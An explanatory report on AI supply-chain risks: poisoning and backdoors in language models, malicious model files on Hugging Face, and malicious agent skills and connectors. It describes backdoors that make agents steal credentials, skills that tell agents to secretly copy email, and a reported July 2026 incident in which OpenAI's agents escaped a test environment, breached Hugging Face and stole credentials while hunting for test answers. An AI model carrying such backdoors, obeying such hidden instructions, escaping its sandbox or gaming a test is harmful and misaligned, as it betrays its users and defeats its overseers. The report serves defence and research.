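The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 420,000. The table compares that total with the number of tokens an attacker would need to supply if success depended on controlling 0.1% of the data. The last row is a hypothetical dataset far larger than any in the experiment.

| Training data | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
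|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | About 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

The old assumption was that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, so collecting more text would make the attack harder. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, collecting more text doesn't make the attack harder, and may make it easier because the developer has to draw on more websites. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models compensate for the dilution of poisoned documents by learning from fewer examples.

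Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in a more harmful backdoor. In *SilentCall*, they fine-tuned an AI agent to send away its user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. This backdoor needed more poisoned examples than the one in the original study. No run with fewer than 750 produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are a weaker test of dilution than the original study.

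In these runs, clean data kept the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent usually learned to steal credentials even without the trigger, which makes the attack much easier to catch.

Other experiments contradict the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text that subtly favoured a person, religion or country. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones as it did with 4,000 and 6,000. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, so the result depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

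The share also matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after poisoning, and found that the damage roughly follows

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the dataset doubles, ε halves and the damage falls by a factor of 2ᵃ. Dilution does work against this kind of harm.

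A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so the model learns little from it about what to do when the trigger appears. Clean text does affect a model's opinions and general competence, and more of it moves them back towards normal. This can't be the full explanation, because *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed 600 poisoned ones sometimes strengthened the effect. The kind of clean data also mattered. With 4% of the examples poisoned and the rest general instructions, the model almost never picked up the planted persona, but it did when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones. The safest reading of the research is that 250 documents is the result for one behaviour and that there is no universal threshold.

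### Getting documents into the dataset

The 250 documents were already in the training data when the experiment began. An attacker would have to get them there.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that poisoning training data could be cheap. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, a stranger can buy the name and change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, at about $60. Publishing a checksum for each image would let users reject substitutes, but they would also reject images that the owners had changed innocently. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which Souly and colleagues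 equate to about 0.27% of a typical training dataset.

Wikipedia and expired websites are small parts of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at public comment sections instead. They simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages so as not to affect real sites, and estimated the chance that a planted comment survives each stage:

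- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments on those pages survived when software extracted the text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Automated commenting could handle that many, but the operation would be much bigger and more visible than posting to 250 pages. The 0.13% estimate covers one developer's published filters and could be too high, because it doesn't account for spam protection that isn't visible in a stored page.

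### Whether a backdoor survives later training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) gave an early reason to doubt that fine-tuning removes whatever pretraining let in. The researchers trained models to misbehave when given a cue such as a particular year. As Microsoft (2026) recounts, a range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour. It was also more likely to persist in larger models. However, the researchers had planted it after pretraining, so they had far more control than someone posting text on the web.

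*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) closed much of that gap. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data for every later stage to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. The agent had 32 attempts at each test prompt, and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt produced the command.

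With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that occurs in ordinary text, such as a company's name in a file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. A rare trigger, which an attacker would have to put in the agent's input, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

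These results are more worrying than gibberish, but the attack needed far more poisoned documents. At 0.1%, the dataset contained about 500,000 of them. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and the rate was only 0.8% in another run with 20 times as many documents, so chance clearly plays a large part at this level. All the models were also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour.

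Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result with a different kind of poison, comments that favoured one company over a competitor. In their largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

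The trigger may again explain the difference. Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of examples of balanced, helpful answers, which could weaken a general bias, but it rarely includes examples of how to behave when an unknown trigger is present. The two teams also measured success differently, and 32 attempts will reveal a tendency that one attempt would usually miss.

### Medical errors and the Pravda network

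Poisoning can be dangerous without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on the tests that developers normally use, so a hospital that chose its model by those scores would have had no warning. The researchers measured poison as a share of the dataset, and 0.001% is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

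All of these researchers poisoned their own models. The best-known suspected attempt in the real world is by the Pravda network, which consists of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

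The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, which it had tested on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, Lawfare reports. According to Nukta, NewsGuard also estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and concluded that Western AI systems had absorbed them.

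An academic study that October found much less disinformation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The researchers attribute those references mainly to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered, so a chatbot searching for an obscure invented story may find only the sites that invented it.

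The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard tested claims that the network had promoted, some of which are likely to fall into data voids. Its 33% figure is a reasonable warning about such claims but weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet propaganda. The academic study used only 13 prompts, which can't rule out grooming on other subjects.

More importantly, neither study examined any training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and one that links to a Pravda site probably found it that way. A better test would put the same questions to a chatbot with its search turned off, and compare models trained before and after the network expanded. If a chatbot finds the propaganda by searching, the company can block the website from its search results in an afternoon, but if the model has learned it, removing it may require more training. For now, there is only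 weak evidence that the network's huge output of propaganda has changed what models learn.

### Filtering the data and recording where it came from

Filters look for poison before training begins, when it is easiest to remove, but their success depends heavily on what the poison looks like. Draganov and colleagues tested a filter that looks for unusual word frequencies and another that uses an AI model to judge each example. Both caught 100% of the poison in a dataset that used a conspicuous trigger word. Against the team's own subtle poison, no filter caught more than 6%, even when the team told the AI judge what the attack was and how it worked. The word filter flagged 4–5% of poisoned examples and 3.6% of clean ones, so it did little better than guessing.

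Developers can also rewrite the data, and some already use AI models to rephrase web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and similar poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, rephrasing every answer usually weakened the planted bias without eliminating it.

Filters also have to be very thorough if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents. Suppose 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter and 250 are enough for the attack to work. A filter that removes 95% of them leaves 500, so the attack still works. To stop it, the filter has to remove more than 97.5% without discarding too many of the billions of clean documents. If success depended instead on the poisoned share of the data, a 95% filter would force the attacker to plant 20 times as much text, which might well be impossible.

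Developers can judge text by its provenance without having to recognise the poison in it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot recent additions. These ideas are sensible, but the team did not measure how well they work. Developers would also lose some useful text. That loss matters most in languages with little writing online, where an attacker can also more easily supply a larger share of the text.

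The furniture shop has a smaller version of this problem, because customers wrote half of every old chat. It could fine-tune only on chats from completed orders and check for near-identical messages from new accounts. It can't screen the developer's pretraining data, so it has to rely on tests of the finished model.

### Scanning finished models

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, tries to extract a backdoor's trigger from the model. Models tend to memorise some of their training data, including the examples that planted a backdoor. The scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of this data, then ranks them by how strongly they dominate the model's attention and how predictable they make its output. Users don't need to know the trigger in advance, but they need the model's weights, so they can't scan a model that they can only use over the internet.

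*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten clean models would still have about a 25% chance of passing all 13.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A broader trigger may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 passages that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the full tool.

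Two other methods show how much the results depend on the conditions:

| Method | Poisoned models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Audit in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), told which task to check | 61–64 of 108 | Not comparable |
| The same audit, finding the task itself | 53–56 of 108 | 1 of 30 clean models |
| Weight comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) | All those tested | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |

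The audit did better on strong backdoors. When given the task to check, it found 45–49 of the 53 that worked at least 60% of the time. It did worst on the models that had received the least poison. The weight comparison found every backdoor, but its original version also flagged two clean models because their developers had trained them more slowly. A customer who downloads a model from a hub often doesn't know how its maker trained it, so such errors could be common in practice.

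False alarms matter because most models are presumably clean. Suppose a model hub checked 10,000 models, of which ten were poisoned. If the full audit performed as it did in testing, it would find about five of the ten and wrongly flag about 330 clean models. Someone would have to investigate all the flagged models, and about five poisoned ones would still be available for download, having passed the audit.

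Questioning a model can also help reveal poisoning, but mostly in simple cases. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, an AI judge flagged something odd in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean one. The judge did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

For agents, checking what the model does may be more practical. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each action before it runs. A small, fast classifier flags actions that look dangerous, and a second model uses the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor doesn't need access to the model's weights. It caught every attempt to steal credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. However, all the attempts used the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would handle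 a variety of attacks.

If the furniture shop's assistant can issue refunds, the shop could use a simpler check, in which ordinary software compares each refund with the order record and holds any that breaks the returns policy. That would block false refunds from a poisoned model even if nobody discovered the trigger.

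## Hugging Face: malicious model files and a break-in at the hub

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and users can upload their own. A poisoned model does harm through its output, but a model file can also attack the computer that opens it, before the model processes any text. An attacker can upload such a file, take over a name that people trust, or break into the hub and alter someone else's model. In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, but they appear not to have altered its public models.

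### How opening a model file can run code

Saving a model writes the objects in a computer's memory to a file, and loading the file rebuilds them. Many Python programs do this with pickle, a format built into the language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. Some instructions import a function by name and others call it, because complicated objects sometimes need a function to rebuild them.

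*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest attack. One instruction in the model file imports the function that runs operating-system commands, and a later one calls it with the attacker's command. Python follows both while loading the file, so the command runs with the same access as the program that opened it.

Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that holds only numerical data and so contains no instructions for a computer to run. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 formats and rated safetensors and GGUF, another popular format, as secure. It rated pickle and its close relatives as insecure. TensorFlow and Keras formats fell in between because they allow custom components that can sometimes run code.

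Safetensors does not protect against backdoors learned in training or malicious code in files distributed with the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on malicious configuration files that run code during loading while the model file stays unchanged.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%, including some published by OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

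People who need a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. This blocks the simple attack but also some harmless models. One such loader, PickleBall, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 of the 51 in YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images. Users whose models won't load may be tempted to turn the restriction off, and Nguyen and colleagues found that developers frequently bypass such settings.

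### Flagged models and malicious models

Zhao and colleagues also looked for real attacks by running a scanner for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The scanner unpacked each file and traced whether its code led to dangerous functions, such as those that run commands or open network connections. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, the scanner found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and others stole passwords from the browser.

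A few months later, the security company Protect AI, which scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, published a figure thousands of times higher. Its *4M Models Scanned* reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" as of April 2025.

The issues came from 51,700 models, an average of about seven each. Protect AI also scanned more of the hub than the 2024 study did, covering 1.41 million repositories. About 3.7% of those had at least one issue, compared with 0.013% of models in the 2024 study, so the flagged share was still nearly 300 times as high.

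Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what each team counted. Protect AI treats code that can run without the user's approval as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This is a sensible policy for warning users, but it means a harmless model can be flagged for using pickle's ordinary features. JFrog, another company that scans the hub, first flags models that run code while loading and then checks whether the code is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label isn't the same as a malicious finding from JFrog.

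*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from the hub. Its tool flagged 23, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious. That is about one in 3,400, compared with one in 7,700 in 2024. The higher rate doesn't show that attacks have become more common, because the newer study covered only two frameworks, both of which use files that can carry code. Both figures are minimums, since a tool can miss malware.

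Nguyen and colleagues counted 16,977 flagged models in Protect AI's public database as of January 2026. This is a third of the company's April 2025 figure, but it seems more likely that the two counts covered different things than that the hub had become much cleaner. More than a fifth of the flagged models appeared in at least one public software project on GitHub. One popular model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had been downloaded more than 655,000 times and appeared in 449 projects. It was flagged because its pickle file could run code when loaded, which is a reason for care but not evidence that anyone had put malware in it.

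Hugging Face's most serious label, "unsafe", may not mean that a file is malicious. Qin and colleagues reported that, of 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, the hub had marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". When they later tested scanners, they counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless.

### Old names and new owners

Programs usually fetch a model by its publisher's account name followed by the model's name. If the publisher deletes or renames its account, the old account name may become available. A stranger can then register it and upload a different model under the same model name. Programs that still use the old address will download the stranger's model, with no change to their code.

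Zhao and colleagues call this "AI Jacking" and warn that attackers could use it to exploit the trust people still place in a respected organisation's name. If the furniture shop's assistant downloads its model whenever the server restarts, and the small company that published the model has closed, the shop could restart the same program and get a model from a stranger. If the stranger uses safetensors and hides a backdoor in the weights, the file will look clean, so this attack could easily be missing from the counts of malicious models.

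Attackers can also impersonate a trusted publisher by choosing a name that closely resembles a popular one, or by using a leaked access token to enter the real publisher's account. Hugging Face runs a bot that converts models to the safer safetensors format and proposes the new version to their owners. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let it impersonate this bot. An attacker could have used the method to send changes to any model whose owner trusted the bot.

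### What the July 2026 intruders could reach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could exploit software weaknesses when some of the models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They were active inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and explained that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

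The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents used weaknesses in that process to run code on the company's servers. The hub faced a version of its users' risk when it opened a stranger's file on a machine that held valuable credentials.

OpenAI's later technical report lists what the agents reached:

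- They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets.
- They gained administrator-level access to at least one cluster, a group of servers managed together.
- They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone with such a credential may be able to replace the user's models without breaking into the hub.

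Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intrusion went further than the agents' access to five customer datasets, which is all that many accounts mention. That figure covers only customer content. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts on its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still obtained one record containing 136 keys.

### Whether they altered anything

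Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the hub). It had also checked its own published software and found it clean. It maintained that conclusion in a much longer account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

The investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs the agents had left on an outside server, and compared them with Hugging Face's own records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the other checks. Hugging Face reviewed changes to its code and automated build processes. The fingerprints of its published packages and container images matched the expected values. It also found that the agents had read an internal database but not written to it, and its network records ruled out bulk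 copying.

Fingerprints are strong evidence when the company knows the correct value, as it does for its own software. Models are harder to check because thousands of owners legitimately change them, and noze's summary is less specific about how the company examined them. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out how the agents had disguised their data.

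OpenAI's report mostly supports Hugging Face's conclusion. In noze's summary, the review found no unauthorised changes to the company's code. However, OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal, which set off an automated process, but that nothing from it entered a release. Dubach's narrower wording, that no unauthorised change shipped, is consistent with both accounts.

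The other complication is that the agents used some public datasets to pass commands and store stolen files. OpenAI says one agent "repurposed" a public dataset repository. It is unclear from that word whether the repository had belonged to someone else. Using datasets this way is still very different from secretly changing data that people use for training, and OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion doesn't mention any altered models.

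Therefore, probably no public model was altered. The two companies reached compatible conclusions from different records, but both have an interest in the answer, and noze noted in its summary that independent forensic confirmation was still missing. The intruders also had little reason to change a model, because they wanted test answers, which they could get by copying files. An attacker with the same access and a different goal might have tried to change one.

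### What an altered model would have done downstream

The harm would have depended on what the attacker changed. Malicious code in a popular pickle file would run on the computer of anyone who loaded it without a restricted loader. The most popular file that Qin and colleagues found is downloaded about 240,000 times a day. If a file like that had stayed altered for two and a half days, roughly as long as the agents were inside, people would have downloaded the malicious version about 600,000 times. That is five times as many as the malicious LiteLLM downloads in March, although in both cases one user can account for many downloads.

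A backdoor planted in the weights of a safetensors file would not run any code on users' machines, but it would be harder to undo. Hugging Face could restore the original file within minutes but could not recall copies that companies had already adapted or built into products. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, and more than 1,200 applications on the hub that used flagged models. A private copy of the hub, such as Ant Group's, could also keep an altered file after Hugging Face had corrected the original.

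An attacker could do the most damage by changing Hugging Face's own software. Developers install the company's libraries to download and run models, so malicious code in a library would also reach people who use only safetensors. The agents had write access to some of the company's code, so the most important result of the company's checks was that the package fingerprints matched.

### Scanning, signatures and checks by users

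Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but usually labels a suspicious model and leaves it available. Publishers could sign their models. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal for this by Meiklejohn and colleagues, who argue that models face much the same supply chain problem as software packages. Users can also check what they download. The table compares these defences.

| Route | Scanning by the hub | Signature from the publisher | Checks by the user |
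|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Catches many attacks, with many false alarms | No help if the publisher is the attacker | Using only safetensors closes this route |
| Backdoor in the weights | Scans for malicious code won't find it | No help if the publisher's own training data was poisoned | Tests can miss it, but limits on what the model may do reduce the harm |
| Re-registered name | No help if the new file looks clean | Exposes the stranger if users know whose signature to expect | Asking for an exact earlier version makes the download fail |
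| Break-in at the hub | An intruder might switch it off or change its labels | Exposes a change if the hub doesn't hold the signing key | A fingerprint recorded before the break-in exposes a change |

Hugging Face scans model files with a tool called PickleScan, which looks largely at the names of the functions a file imports. The same function can be used harmlessly in one model and maliciously in another, so names are a poor guide to whether a file is safe. In Qin and colleagues' tests, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged nearly all of the harmless files. ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms but could scan only about 70% of the test files.

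None of the three scanners could scan a set of malicious files whose packaging hid the pickle data from them, although the software that loads models would still have found and run it. A failed scan should not count as a pass, so *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of three scanners, records incomplete scans and errors separately. On the hub, about 7% of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified had no valid scan result, including one from IBM with 2.6 million downloads a month.

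Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and checks how each function is used. It detected all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. At that rate, the 9,544 pickle files in their survey would produce about 67 false alarms, few enough for people to investigate, compared with about 2,400 at PickleScan's rate. But the team designed both the scanner and the benchmark, and new attacks may be harder to catch.

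Another approach is to run a model in isolation and watch what it does, since even well-hidden malware has to act eventually. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four real malware samples that were found with runtime detection and reported to Hugging Face. Malware that activates only on a particular date or machine could still stay inactive during the test.

**Signatures.** As with LiteLLM's October release, a genuine signature doesn't make a model safe. But signing would help against a break-in at the hub, as long as publishers sign on their own systems. In July the agents stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, then used it to make valid tokens. If the hub had kept publishers' signing keys in the same place, the agents might have been able to forge those signatures too.

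A developer's signature also stops matching a model once someone modifies and republishes it. To analyse the July attack, Hugging Face used Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, an openly available model. A signature from GLM's developer would not match that version because compression changes the file. Users would need a signature from Nvidia and some evidence of which model Nvidia had compressed. The same applies to fine-tuned models and to pickle files converted to safetensors.

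**Checks by users.** Nguyen and colleagues analysed code from 817 projects that used flagged models and found no sign of a provenance check in any of the recurring patterns. The study covers public code and may miss checks that companies make elsewhere, such as before approving a model for internal use. Still, it suggests that signing would protect few people at first unless loading software checked signatures automatically.

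The furniture shop could get most of the benefit from a few habits. It could choose a safetensors version, refuse any extra code that comes with it, and first open the model on a machine that holds no passwords or customer data. It could then record the file's fingerprint and keep its own copy, so that neither a re-registered name nor a later break-in at the hub would change the model its assistant uses. The shop would still have to watch for warnings about the original, because if the hub removed a malicious model, the shop's copy would remain.

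## Add-ons for AI agents: malicious skills and connectors

The furniture shop could choose a safe model file and still give its assistant a malicious add-on. Most add-ons for AI agents are skills or connectors. A skill gives the agent instructions in a text file, and a connector lets it use an outside service, such as email or a database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for telling agents which tools are available and passing on the agents' requests. Programmers call these connectors MCP servers, even when they run on the user's own computer.

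*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a malicious skill runs with the user's permissions from the start, so it doesn't have to break in. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that nothing separates a skill's authority from the agent's. If the shop's agent can read orders and send email, a skill for writing delivery updates can too.

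### Why a code scanner can miss plain-language attacks

Liu and colleagues found an email skill with instructions for the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient, without asking or telling the user. The skill needed no malicious code because the agent already had a legitimate way to send email. Scanners that look for dangerous functions, like those that check model files on Hugging Face, would find nothing.

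A scanner can also search the text for suspicious phrases, or use an AI model to read it. But attackers can keep rewording an instruction, and the same instruction can be legitimate in another setting. For example, some companies want a hidden copy of every outgoing email for their records.

Liu and colleagues found 632 flaws in the malicious skills they confirmed, 84% of them in the instruction file and only 8.5% in code files. The problem is less new than this suggests, because instruction files often contain ordinary commands to download and run a program that a scanner can recognise. About a third of the flaws were attacks that manipulate the agent's instructions.

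Human reviewers can also miss instructions hidden in malicious skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills submitted to the malware-scanning service.

### postmark-mcp: one added line

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025 a developer copied the code of its official connector and published the copy on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to the security company Koi, the first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. The agent had no way to notice, because the connector reported that the emails had been sent.

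The developer uploaded the package on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the malicious update to 17 September. The package was therefore harmless for only about two days, which doesn't fit Koi's presentation of the case as a warning about tools that behave well for months before turning malicious. A trusted company's name probably did more to attract users than the package's own record.

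Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day is also shaky, as the company admits. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each accounted for 10 to 50 emails a day. But npm recorded only 1,643 downloads in total, including those of the harmless versions.

A three-day installation delay would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM packages, but it might not have been enough here. The package's entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, is *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which appeared on 26 September, nine days after the update. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi got in touch, but copies that people had already installed could go on forwarding email.

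### ClawHub: 341 malicious skills in the first audit

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, messages and calendars. They can find skills for it on ClawHub, a public registry. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones.

Koi attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills looked professional, but their documentation told users to install another program first. This "prerequisite" was malware that could steal passwords and, on Apple computers, cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers hosted it elsewhere and put the Windows version in a password-protected archive that antivirus software couldn't scan. Of the 335 skills, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools and 29 had names resembling "ClawHub".

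The other six were more varied. Two did search a prediction market, but a line buried in the code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and stole the agent's stored credentials, much as the altered LiteLLM packages did.

Most attacks on ClawHub adapted old tricks to agent skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86% of which relied on a fake prerequisite. That share reflects what a few large campaigns preferred, and is probably a poor guide to what a more inventive attacker could do.

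### Why estimates run from 0.16% to 12%

Koi's first audit of ClawHub found that 12% of its skills were malicious. An academic study by Liu and colleagues found that 0.16% were malicious among 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.

The researchers first searched the skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed each one separately, and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged that it probably or definitely was. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, and the registries have since removed them all.

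| Study | Skills examined | Basis for the count | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | Company's own checks | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Company's own checks | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries | Observed behaviour and two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

Much of the gap comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc, which flooded a small registry. Without it, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the academic figure. A single group also accounted for 85 of the 157 skills in the academic count.

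The stricter standard of proof also lowers the count, because a skill that asks a person to download something may do nothing in a test environment. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Another 93% contained dormant triggers that hadn't activated within the 60-second test. Applying the 1.9% to all the unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the rate to 0.24%. If every dormant trigger also turned out to be malicious, which is unlikely, the rate would be around 4%. The researchers call their count a lower bound.

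Studies also differ on whether to count copies of the same skill. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious cases confirmed by hand, mostly from ClawHub, and counts a skill again if someone republished it under another name.

### The figures in late 2026

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, the broadest recent measurement, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August. They labelled 206 malicious and 132 suspicious, or 5.4% together. On skillsmp alone, a slightly broader measure gave 6.6%, about 35 times the rate Liu and colleagues had confirmed there in January.

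This is poor evidence that skillsmp got worse. Pandey and colleagues relied on scores from an AI model, and about a third of the skills that showed any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which also have legitimate users. The sample excluded the most popular skills and those nobody used. Repeating a scan gave the same verdict only 84% of the time. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the scanner. The 5.4% is best read as the share of skills worth a closer look.

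Other late figures give the number of attacks but not a rate. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count from the security company Acronis. This count is lower than Koi's 824 in February, but the two companies may have counted different things.

Later that month, AIR Security described TrojanPony, a campaign that had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular programming skills since July. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public code repositories still carried the malware on 26 November. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers and had been infected through a stolen access token.

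TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports the largest figure, 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills. The attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, so some of those downloads may have been harmless.

### When the agent chooses the component

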